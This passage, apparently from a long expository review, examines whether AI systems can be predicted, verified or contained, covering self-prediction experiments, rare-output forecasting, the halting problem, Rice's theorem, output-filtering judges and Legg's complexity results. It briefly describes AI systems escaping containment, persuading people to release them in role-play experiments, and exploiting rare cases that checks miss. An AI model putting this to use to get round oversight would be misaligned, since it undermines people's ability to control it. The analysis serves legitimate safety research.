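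The researchers proposed that a model predicts itself by simulation, working out internally what it would answer and then finding the second letter of that answer. This would explain why the advantage disappeared for longer answers. No model could predict the main character's name in a story it was about to write, or the length of its reply, better than by always guessing the most common answer, presumably because it couldn't run through a whole story internally before replying. The advantage also disappeared in predicting whether a model would change its answer if the user challenged it. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 percent.

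If the model is simulating itself, it has an advantage because it contains the program it has to predict, as someone with a copy of Deep Blue would. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that such a model has access to something outsiders lack, but deny that this amounts to observing its own thoughts. Song and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that models are better at predicting similar models, and each model is most similar to itself. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they found no further advantage after accounting for similarity. Both explanations are discouraging for anyone trying to predict a much more intelligent mind, because they would have no copy of it and it probably wouldn't resemble their own.

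Newer studies disagree about how much information a model has about itself that an outsider can't get. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which a model read a false statement, such as one that puts the capital of France in Rome, and had to predict whether its internal activity would lean towards the truth or the falsehood. They gave the same task to a very simple classifier that received only a numerical code for two of the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", and nothing from the model's later processing.

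For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right 57 percent of the time on one version of the task and 50 percent on the other, while the model itself was right 48 and 42 percent of the time. For Llama 3 70B the scores were closer, at 50 and 55 percent for the classifier and 46 and 54 percent for the model. The classifier was far less capable than either model, but it predicted a fact about each one at least as well as the model did, because the answer depended mostly on the question and the classifier had hundreds of labelled examples to learn from.

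On the other side, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations of its answers were more useful for predicting what it would do next than explanations from an unrelated model that had given the same answers. A third model made the predictions using one explanation or the other, and the result held in every family of models tested. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, calls the evidence for this kind of self-knowledge mixed.

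### Can a stronger model predict a weaker one?

If a gap in ability were the only obstacle, a strong model should find a weak one easy to predict. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested recent models on a task of this kind. The researchers looked for odd behaviour by smaller models in real conversations, then changed the user's message to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code contained a function with two inputs named "max" and "min", but "max" didn't set the maximum. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

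A predictor saw the original conversation and a proposed change, and estimated the chance that the change would make a large difference. The main predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, was far more capable than the two models it had to predict, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 8B. Karvonen and colleagues also gave it three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions, but none of them improved its predictions. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

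Earlier studies had found that such tools helped detect behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but here nobody had planted the cause. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the message and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. One tool's output identified that part of the message as the cause in only 0.6 percent of the cases where it was. So a predictor that is more intelligent than the system it predicts can still gain nothing from seeing that system's internal workings.

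The test also left out behaviour that Karvonen and colleagues didn't expect anyone to predict. When they made trivial changes to a request for a story, the main character's name might change from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. This unpredictability has little to do with intelligence, since it appears in small models much less capable than their predictors.

Training on the right examples helped more than the tools did. After Karvonen and colleagues trained smaller models on the results of thousands of these experiments, the models became substantially better at predicting how a change would affect their own answers, even for messages from a different source. But Karvonen's and Binder's teams both admit that anyone who can run the model doesn't need such predictions, because they can make the change and see what happens.

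### Forecasting what nobody has tested

Prediction is more valuable when the model can't be run, because the task is new or the behaviour is too rare to appear in a test. For new tasks, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes having language models rate each question's demands on a set of general scales. A separate program, called an assessor, then uses the ratings to predict whether a particular model will succeed.

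An assessor can be much simpler than the model it predicts, and one version is a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula. With a single demand d and a model of ability a, the formula would be

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)).

A model with an ability of 4 would then have an 88 percent chance of success on a question that demands 2, and a 27 percent chance on one that demands 5. The assessor doesn't need to know the answer to either question to predict an outcome such as whether the model will be right. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommended this sort of forecast. Someone must still rate the demands correctly, which becomes harder when the questions are beyond the rater.

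Small tests can miss rare behaviour. A developer might test a model on a thousand queries, see no harmful answer, and then release it to users who send a million queries a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures, for each test query, the probability that the model would produce a given harmful output, even if it never does so in the test. The method uses the largest of these probabilities to estimate how quickly queries become rarer as their risk rises, then extends this pattern to a much larger number of queries.

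Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose one test query in ten has at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the harmful output, one in a hundred has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance, and one in a thousand has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, one query in 100,000 will have at least a 1 in 100 chance. No test query came close to that, but if the model receives a million queries a day, about ten of them will have a chance that high.

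The paper applied its method to specific harmful outputs, using the probability of telltale keywords in them. The method could effectively forecast how often users would send especially dangerous queries when the test had contained none. The choice of formula for the tail made a large difference. A log-normal curve, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, somewhat underestimated the most extreme queries and so severely underestimated their frequency.

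A developer can make these forecasts without understanding why the model behaves as it does or being as intelligent as the model. The forecasts assume that users' queries resemble the test queries. If many users deliberately try to get the harmful output, dangerous queries will arrive far more often than forecast. Retraining the model would also change the probabilities, so the developer would have to measure them again.

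## What do the halting problem and Rice's theorem prove about predicting a machine?

Developers can use tests to estimate how often a program will do something harmful. Computability theory, the study of which problems an algorithm can solve, shows that no method can determine with certainty, for every program, whether it will ever do harm. The theorems fall well short of proving that nobody could predict or control a superintelligent machine, although some writers draw that conclusion.

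### The halting problem

Some programs eventually stop, or halt, and others run forever. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 obviously halts. A harder case is a program that searches for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and halts if it finds any. The program takes only a few lines, but nobody knew whether it would halt until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994. It runs forever, because there are no such numbers.

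The halting problem is to find one algorithm that gives the right answer for every program and every input. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that is still going after a year might halt the next day. In 1936 Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently proved that there is no such algorithm. The usual proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that an algorithm H correctly reports, for any program and input, whether the program halts.
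2. Use H to write a new program, D, which takes the text of a program as its input. D runs H to find out whether that program would halt if given its own text.
3. D then does the opposite. If H reports "halts", D runs forever, and if H reports "runs forever", D halts.
4. Now give D its own text. Whatever H reports about D, D does the opposite, so H is wrong.
5. This contradicts the first step, so H can't exist.

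A diagonal construction makes a predictor wrong by computing its prediction and doing the opposite. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, a preprint later published in a journal, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the same construction to a program that checks AI systems for safety. They imagine an AI system that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the system's own code. The system produces a forbidden output for at least one input if the checker approves it, and never produces one if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong either way.

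### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021; preprint 2016) prove that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will harm people. For any program T and input I, they build a program called HaltHarm. It first runs T on I in isolation, so that this step can't affect anyone. If T halts, HaltHarm then carries out an operation that harms people and ends in finite time.

HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T halts on I. An algorithm that could detect harm in every program could be used on HaltHarm to determine whether T halts, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible. For example, if T searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, it never halts, so HaltHarm is harmless, but before 1994 nobody could have known this without proving the theorem.

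The proof is valid, and it doesn't depend on anything specific to harm. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial semantic property. A semantic property concerns what a program does on its inputs, not how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

The proof is much the same. If a program that never produces any output lacks a given property, we can choose another program, S, that has it. We can then build a program that runs T on I and, if T halts, behaves exactly like S. The new program has the property if T halts and lacks it if T runs forever, so an algorithm that could detect the property would solve the halting problem. If the silent program has the property instead, the same proof works with an S that lacks it.

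For instance, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should. But people can recognize what a particular machine has done without a method for judging every possible program, as they did when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. So although displaying superintelligence is also a non-trivial property, it doesn't follow that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived, as Alfonseca and colleagues claim.

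### Does the theorem apply to a particular machine?

The proof about harm shows that no single method can give the right answer for every program. It doesn't rule out finding the answer for a particular program. For example, if T is the program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 and then halts, HaltHarm is plainly harmful.

Alfonseca and colleagues try to bridge this gap with further assumptions. Their superintelligent machine, R, can by definition simulate any program. They assume that its input D, the state of the world, can include anything such a program might take as input, and that R's language has at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no algorithm can contain the machine.

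The conclusion does hold if R is a machine that simply runs whatever program D contains. R is then fixed, but D can contain HaltHarm with any T and I, so no algorithm can pick out all the inputs that would lead R to do harm.

But a machine may be able to run any program without being willing to act on the result. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". Such a man could work through HaltHarm on paper and, if he reached the instruction to harm people, write it down without following it. The conclusion therefore requires R to obey harmful programs as well as simulate them.

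Their definition of containment is also very strict. The controller must block a program whenever it would do harm and allow it otherwise. The theorem rules out only a controller that always does both. A more cautious controller could block every program it couldn't prove harmless, which would keep out all the harmful programs but also some harmless ones.

HaltHarm does harm only through one explicit operation, so a controller could let it run and stop it when it reaches that operation, without predicting anything. Real harm is harder to intercept, since an email, for example, may look innocent until someone acts on it. This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't result from the halting problem.

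### Does the gap in intelligence matter?

These proofs don't depend on the program being cleverer than the predictor. HaltHarm is only slightly longer than T, and neither needs to be intelligent. The proofs rule out a general algorithm, however long or sophisticated, so a superintelligence couldn't solve the halting problem for simple programs either, if it is itself a computer program.

Fox (2024) argues in the preprint *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the same limits would apply even to a machine that isn't an ordinary program. He relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which says that no physical process can compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could not. Quantum computers, for example, may be much faster at some tasks, but an ordinary computer could eventually produce the same answers. The thesis is a conjecture about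 physics and can't be proved mathematically, though Fox thinks current physics strongly supports it.

Undecidability is therefore a different obstacle from the one in Vinge's principle. It applies equally to a person studying a superintelligence, a superintelligence studying a person's spreadsheet, and two equally able programs studying each other, so it gives no reason to expect prediction to get harder as the gap in intelligence grows. The AI researcher Shane Legg proved separate theorems about how complex a predictor must be.

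### Traits that Rice's theorem does not cover

Rice's theorem covers only non-trivial semantic properties, which concern what a program computes, though Alfonseca and colleagues describe it as covering any non-trivial property. Anyone can tell whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines, for example, by counting them.

Fox builds his objection on this distinction. Programs that always give the same outputs have the same semantic properties. But a programmer can always slow a program down with pointless loops without changing its outputs. If a trait requires answering within some time limit, the original program may have the trait while the slowed copy lacks it. In that case the trait isn't semantic, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

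Fox thinks that intelligence is probably a trait of this kind. If ChatGPT took a year to answer each question, people would think it less intelligent, however good the answers were. He makes the same argument about morality, using the example of a self-driving bus carrying twenty children that has less than a second to avoid going over a cliff. A program that deliberates too long will cause the worst outcome by default. He also thinks containment depends on how a program works as well as on its outputs. A program might write a secret into its memory and then erase it, and an observer with access to the memory could read the secret even though the program never output it.

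Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't settle these cases. He accepts that harmlessness is undecidable if it depends only on outputs, as it does in Alfonseca and colleagues' definition. He also proves that some traits Rice's theorem doesn't cover are undecidable. Suppose we take a finite number of programs that have a trait and count them as lacking it. If the resulting trait depends only on outputs and some programs still have it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the original trait.

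A time limit doesn't make harm much easier to detect either. A program we can call QuickHarm reads an input of n characters and runs T on I for at most n steps. If T has halted by then, QuickHarm does harm. Otherwise it prints "nothing to report" and stops. QuickHarm always finishes in a reasonable time, and it is harmless on every input exactly when T runs forever. So no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it is always both quick and harmless. Fox has found a gap in one proof, but another proof leads to the same conclusion, at least for this trait.

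His remaining evidence about containment is weaker. He says he is more confident that containment is undecidable because of role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky, playing an AI, persuaded people to release him in three of five cases. These experiments may show that people are easy to persuade, but they don't rule out an algorithm that could recognise a contained machine.

### Machines that always stop

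Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can check every AI system, and conclude that developers should build systems that are easier to check. Their first requirement is that a system always halts. Ordinary neural networks meet it because they perform a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, and then produce an answer.

If the input also has a fixed length of L bits, a developer could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs and judge each output. But a 100-word prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 words can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms, so nobody could test them all on a language model. Melo and colleagues admit that checking would often be impractical.

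Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is to filter outputs through another program, the judge, which examines each one before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead gives an answer that the judge is known to accept, such as a polite refusal. The combined system can then never produce an output that the judge would reject, whatever the network inside it does. This guarantee is only as good as the judge, and they say that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

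The guarantee can also fail when developers run the network in a loop, as they do to turn a language model into an agent that takes one action after another. Each step halts, but the agent may not, and a judge that approves each action may still miss the harm the actions cause together. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

They go too far in claiming that guaranteed halting also makes other properties decidable. QuickHarm always halts, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether it is harmless, because its inputs can be of any length. A developer must limit the inputs as well as the running time.

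Melo and colleagues also propose building systems from a finite set of parts and operations already proven to be aligned, meaning they do what their designers intend. They point out that developers could build infinitely many systems this way, all with the same guarantee. But each way of combining the parts must preserve the property. Halting is easy to preserve, because if two programs always halt, running one after the other also halts. Safety may not be as easy to preserve. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), also a preprint, cites research in which individually safe answers from a model could be combined to reveal harmful information.

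### Does finite hardware avoid the problem?

The halting problem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with M bits of memory has only 2ᴹ possible states. If it runs for more steps than that without outside input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable for such a computer in principle, but the number of steps to check can be impractically large. A memory of 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text, has about 10³⁰¹ possible states.

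In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that these limits apply even in principle to finite machines. AGI means a system with general intelligence at a human level or above. The preprint relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true of all finite structures, such as finite tables or networks.

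The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program, a logician can write a statement that describes a complete record of its run. The first row gives the starting position, each later row follows from the one before by the program's rules, and some row shows that the program has halted. Such a finite record exists if and only if the program halts. So an algorithm that could tell whether the statement is false of every finite structure would solve the halting problem.

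Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible configuration of hardware. He grants that a developer can check any single configuration by exhaustive search. But he replies to Melo and colleagues that a safety guarantee must cover every finite configuration an AGI might later turn itself into, and that no general method can provide that guarantee.

The theorem is correct, but it is only a partial objection to Melo and colleagues. It rules out a method that works for every statement about finite structures. A particular statement may still have a proof that covers all finite structures, just as mathematicians can prove that a method of addition works for numbers of any length. A developer could also limit the size of the hardware, which leaves a finite number of configurations to check, though far too many to try one by one. Melo and colleagues want to verify systems of a particular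 design, so the objection applies to them only if such a system could turn into almost anything.

### Machines that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita therefore also considers programs that rewrite themselves, treating self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. Whether they match in this way is a non-trivial semantic property of the original program, so the result follows from Rice's theorem.

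He then draws a stronger conclusion, that even if people know the present version is safe, no algorithm can tell whether the next one will be. His own example contradicts this. In it, a program has the desired property if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification keeps the program's answer for the input 0 and removes all the others. The next version therefore never has the property, and anyone who knows that the present version has it can tell that the next one won't. The theorem is still true in this case, but only because no algorithm can tell which programs have the property to begin with.

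A different argument supports a version of his conclusion. A program that does nothing today except write the program that will replace it tomorrow is harmless today. But the replacement could be HaltHarm with any T and I, so no algorithm can tell in every case whether the replacement will be harmless.

He also claims that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and so only for narrow AI. A clock program that rewrites itself every minute to show the new time is a counterexample, because its behaviour never stops changing, yet a programmer can easily prove that it will only ever show the time. An AI system is much more complicated than a clock, and proving that every change preserves its safety might be very hard, but his theorem doesn't show that such a proof is impossible.

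### How long would checking take?

For finite systems that always halt, the more relevant question is how long a check would take. In the preprint *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that checking whether an AI system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. When the answer to a coNP problem is no, a single counterexample proves it, and a computer can check that counterexample quickly. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest of this kind, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of one quickly, though nobody has proved it.

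Yao starts with a logical formula of m true-or-false variables and builds a system that takes m bits as input. The system gives a safe output if the bits make the formula true and an unsafe one if they make it false, so it is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for every input. Checking whether a formula is true for every input is coNP-complete, so checking whether the system is perfectly safe is at least as hard.

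Yao extends the result to systems that may make mistakes on a very small fraction of inputs. If the formula is false for just one combination, the system fails on one input in 2ᵐ, so his proof works only if the permitted error rate is below that. The table shows how small this is.

| Input bits (m) | Possible inputs | Error rates the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | Below about 1 in 1,000 |
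| 20 | About 1 million | Below about 1 in 1 million |
| 29 | About 537 million | Below about 1 in 537 million |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ | Below about 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Yao thinks society will demand an error rate of at most one in a billion from powerful AI systems. Even at that rate, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would fail about once every 11.6 days. He claims this requirement falls in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. But his proof covers an error rate of one in a billion only if the system has fewer than a billion possible inputs, and a computer could test them all. For larger systems, three billion random tests without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that the error rate on inputs drawn the same way was below one in a billion.

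Yao argues that developers should plan for the worst case and not rely on random tests alone, because a capable AI system with the wrong goals would look for rare cases to exploit. This is a good reason to worry about rare failures. However, his proof concerns a different kind of worst case. It shows that some systems are hard to check, but not that the systems developers build are among them.

Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar claim about finite systems, using PSPACE, a class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps only over a very long time. He concludes that some safety checks would take exponential time, assuming that computers can't solve all PSPACE problems quickly. That assumption is slightly too weak to support his conclusion, because it rules out only running times that grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, and some growth rates lie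 between that and exponential.

Großmann lists hardness results for neural networks themselves. Checking even simple properties of ReLU networks, a common type, is NP-complete, so it is about as hard as Yao's problem. For a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models, checking is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Großmann calls these "general worst-case results" and says they don't imply that every restricted system is hard to check. He still thinks the worst case is the right standard for a general guarantee, which must hold in rare cases too.

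Guy Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks in 2017. In the same paper, they introduced Reluplex, a program they used to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 artificial neurons each. Each neuron is either on or off, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations, but Reluplex could rule out huge numbers of them at once. Modern language models are vastly larger, so this success doesn't show that anyone could check them the same way.

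### Which proofs are still possible?

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate how hard it is to analyse even tiny programs. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before halting, among all halting programs with the same number of internal states. Even a six-state program can write more than 10¹⁸²⁶⁷ symbols before it halts. When they wrote, every attempt to prove that a program never halts had failed for about 40 five-state programs. They thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligent machine, with many more states, would be even harder to analyse.

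In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state cases, using general methods for most of the programs and separate arguments for a few hard ones. It proved that the longest-running five-state program that halts does so after 47,176,870 steps. This result is consistent with the undecidability of the halting problem, which never ruled out an answer for these particular programs. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, because a programmer can write a long program so that others can easily check it, and nobody designed the hard five-state programs to be understood.

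However, no fixed set of true axioms can prove, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. If one could, a computer could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching through all possible proofs, since either the program would halt or the search would find a proof that it never does. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Gumbau Mezquita uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue similarly that some AI systems would be safe even though nobody could prove it from a given set of axioms.

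Developers can avoid building those systems by choosing a design and writing its proof together, as programmers already do for some critical software. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that the core of an operating system called seL4, about 8,700 lines in the programming language C, does what its specification requires. They could do this even though no algorithm can verify every C program, because they needed to verify only this one.

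Alfonseca and colleagues object that such methods work only for highly restricted programs, such as train schedulers, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty couldn't be restricted in this way. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from their theorem. A proof about such a machine would also need a precise definition of harm and an accurate model of how the machine's actions affect the world. Großmann makes this point about proposals for AI with guaranteed safety, and he considers an accurate model a strong assumption in open and changing environments.

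## Must a predictor be as complex as the thing it predicts?

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showed that a simple program can learn to predict some extremely complex things, but a program that can predict everything up to a given level of complexity must be about that complex itself. So the fact that a mind is more complex than our own doesn't by itself show that we can't predict it.

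### Measuring complexity

The theorems use Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program measure that Armstrong and Mindermann applied to explanations of behaviour. Here the program has to print an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. The complexity of a sequence ω is

K(ω) = min{|q| : U(q) = ω},

where U is a fixed computer, q is a program that makes U print ω, and |q| is the length of that program in bits. The sequence 010101… has a very low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there aren't enough short programs to go round. Fewer than one list in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the list itself.

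Switching to another programming language changes the complexity of every object by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. The theorems therefore hold only up to a constant. No algorithm can calculate the complexity of every object, because a shorter program that is still running might eventually print the object.

A predictor reads the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol. Legg counts a predictor p as having learned to predict a sequence x₁x₂x₃… if it eventually stops making mistakes. In symbols, there is some number m such that

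p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m.

This standard is lenient because the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and nobody needs to know when it has made its last mistake.

### Simple predictors of complex sequences

A program that always guesses 0 is about as simple as a predictor can be. Yet it can learn a sequence that starts with a million coin tosses and continues with 0s forever, because it makes no mistakes after the first million symbols. The complexity of this sequence is about a million bits, and we can make it as high as we like by adding more tosses.

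A simple predictor can also succeed when the complex part of a sequence recurs, rather than appearing only at the beginning as in the example. Suppose the same million coin tosses repeat forever. A short program could look for the shortest repeating pattern that fits everything so far. It would guess badly during the first million symbols and stop making mistakes soon after the block began to repeat. The program would get the block's million bits of information from the sequence, so it wouldn't need to contain them at the start.

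### The diagonal construction

However, for any predictor there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. The diagonal construction from the halting problem produces one by always printing the opposite of the predictor's guess.

Take a predictor that guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie.

| Symbols so far | Predictor's guess | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
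| None | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The result is the simple alternating sequence 101010…. A second predictor, which guesses 1 first and then always guesses the opposite of the last symbol, would get every symbol right. But applying the same construction to this predictor produces 000000…, a sequence it gets entirely wrong even though the first predictor would get every symbol right.

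Each of these predictors therefore fails completely where the other succeeds, and producing either sequence requires no intelligence. Someone who can't predict an agent may be dealing with a more intelligent mind, or may be using the wrong method.

Giving probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the sequence can always be built from whichever symbol the predictor rates less likely. The predictor then never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 50 percent. According to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), the philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's search for a formal method of learning from experience. Putnam wanted such a method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements.

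A predictor can still do well by combining others. It gives each of them a starting weight, averages their probabilities, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. If the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the real symbol, Sterkenburg shows that the total penalty for the combination exceeds that of any member by at most

−log₂ w,

where w is that member's starting weight. If a member starts with a weight of 1/1,024, for example, the combination does at most 10 bits worse than that member over the whole sequence, however long it is. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed combining all computable predictors in this way. The combination would learn every computable sequence, but no program can carry it out, since the diagonal construction would defeat any program that did.

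### How complex must a general predictor be?

The program that carries out the diagonal construction consists of the predictor and a few extra lines that reverse its guesses. Suppose those lines take 50 bits. A predictor with a complexity of 900 bits then fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 950 bits, so it can't learn every sequence up to 1,000 bits. Any predictor that can do so must have a complexity of more than 950 bits. In general, if p learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n, then

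K(p) > n − c,

where c is the length of the extra lines.

Predictors of about this size exist. Legg describes one that stores a number, h, the count of programs of up to n bits that print endless sequences. At each step it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed enough symbols, then copies the next symbol from one whose output matches the sequence so far. Eventually only the programs that print forever print enough symbols, and the predictor settles on a correct one. For n = 1,000, storing h takes about 1,021 bits.

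This theorem is about a predictor that has to learn every sequence in a huge class, while predicting one agent requires learning only that agent's behaviour. But Legg also proves that for any n there is a single sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, even though the sequence's complexity is only slightly above n. A program generates this sequence by tracking all the predictors shorter than n bits, finding the one with the fewest mistakes so far, and printing the opposite of that predictor's guess. There are finitely many such predictors, so each of them makes infinitely many mistakes.

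### A short predictor with unlimited time

These hard sequences are almost impossible to compute. Legg shows this by describing one short predictor that learns every sequence some program can print reasonably fast, meaning that, from some point on, the program reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It discards the programs whose output doesn't match the symbols seen, then uses the first remaining program in a fixed order to predict the next symbol.

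By the 300th symbol, the limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, far more than any real machine could perform. The short predictor would therefore learn any sequence that a machine could keep printing in practice. For these sequences, the obstacles are time and data, not complexity. After 100 symbols, the predictor would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. If the shortest program for some agent were a trillion bits long, the predictor wouldn't try that program until it had seen a trillion symbols.

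Complexity is also a poor measure of intelligence. A chess program that searches every continuation to the end of the game would fit on a few pages and play perfectly, although it would need far longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move. A list of a trillion coin tosses is far more complex than that program but can't play chess. Legg's theorem shows that a sufficiently general predictor must be complex, but not that complex programs are good at predicting anything.

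### What nobody can prove about powerful predictors

Legg also derives a result that resembles Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any fixed set of true axioms, if a complexity level is high enough, nobody can use the axioms to prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level.

Suppose such a proof exists for n = 1,000,000. A program could then search all possible proofs until it found one like this, and print the predictor the proof was about. The program needs only the axioms, some code for checking proofs and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 30 bits to store, so it might be a few thousand bits long. The predictor it printed would then have a complexity of at most a few thousand bits, but the theorem requires about a million. So no such proof exists. Legg estimates that, for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, the limit is around n = 1,000.

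Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He also concludes that his result limits the mathematical study of "intelligent systems in general", but that conclusion is too broad. A program of 1,000 bits is only about 125 characters long, but the guarantee that nobody can prove covers every sequence such programs could print, including ones that would take absurdly long to compute. When Legg limits the time for computing each symbol, he can prove that a single short predictor learns every sequence within that limit. Engineers who want to know how a predictor will do on realistic problems don't need the guarantee to hold without it.

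### What more computing time can do

In 1965 the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that programs can solve more problems when given more time. Their result is called the time hierarchy theorem. For each of the usual time limits f(n), where n is the length of the input, there is a yes-or-no problem that some program solves in about f(n) × log f(n) steps but that no program solves in substantially fewer than f(n) steps.

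The proof uses diagonalization. One program reads the text of another, runs it on that text for a limited number of steps, and gives the opposite answer. No program that always finishes within the limit can agree with the first program on every input. The extra factor of log f(n) comes from keeping track of the time.

An agent that can use n³ steps can therefore make decisions that no predictor limited to n² steps always gets right. This result comes closer to Vinge's principle than any other in computability or complexity theory, because prediction fails when the agent has a real advantage over the predictor, namely more computing time. But the theorem guarantees only that the predictor will make some errors, not that they will be frequent or important. The agent in the proof also uses its extra time only to contradict other programs. Another agent could waste the time and be easy to predict.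 For example, a chess program could count to a billion before each move and then play the first legal move on its list.

### Computational irreducibility

The problems in the time hierarchy theorem are artificial, but the physicist Stephen Wolfram thinks that much of nature is hard to predict in a similar way. The orbit of an idealised planet has a formula that gives its position at any future time, so an astronomer can calculate that position without working through the earlier ones. Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* describes other systems as computationally irreducible, which means that nobody can predict them without going through almost as many steps as the systems themselves do.

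His main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and at every step its new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, which gives 2⁸ = 256 rules. Under rule 128, a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. This rule has a shortcut, because a cell will be 1 after a million steps only if it and the million cells on each side of it were all 1 at the start. Under rule 110, a cell becomes 0 if all three cells are 1, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, and otherwise it becomes 1. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for rule 110, which can run any computer program if it starts from a suitable row.

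*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues from rule 110 that even a system with only eight simple rules can be impossible to predict by a shortcut. Mathematicians have proved the weaker claim that predicting rule 110 is P-complete, which puts it among the problems least likely to have a fast parallel solution, one that divides the work among many processors. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* explains that this rules out a fast parallel solution only if some problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a moderate time has no such solution. Most computer scientists think such problems exist, but nobody has proved it.

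In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) formally defined a system as irreducible if, roughly, nobody can compute its nth state without passing through the earlier ones. They proved that no method can reach the nth state of such a system faster than simulating it. But *Explaining Emergence* (2023), which uses a similar definition, notes that a rigorous proof that rule 110 is irreducible is still missing. On Wolfram Science, the website of his book, Wolfram writes only that he "strongly" suspects that most complex-looking behaviour is irreducible.

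Even if a mind's thinking were irreducible, someone could still predict what it would do by running a copy of it on a faster computer. Irreducibility also wouldn't show that the mind was intelligent, because rule 110 is irreducible but not intelligent.

### Predicting at a coarser grain

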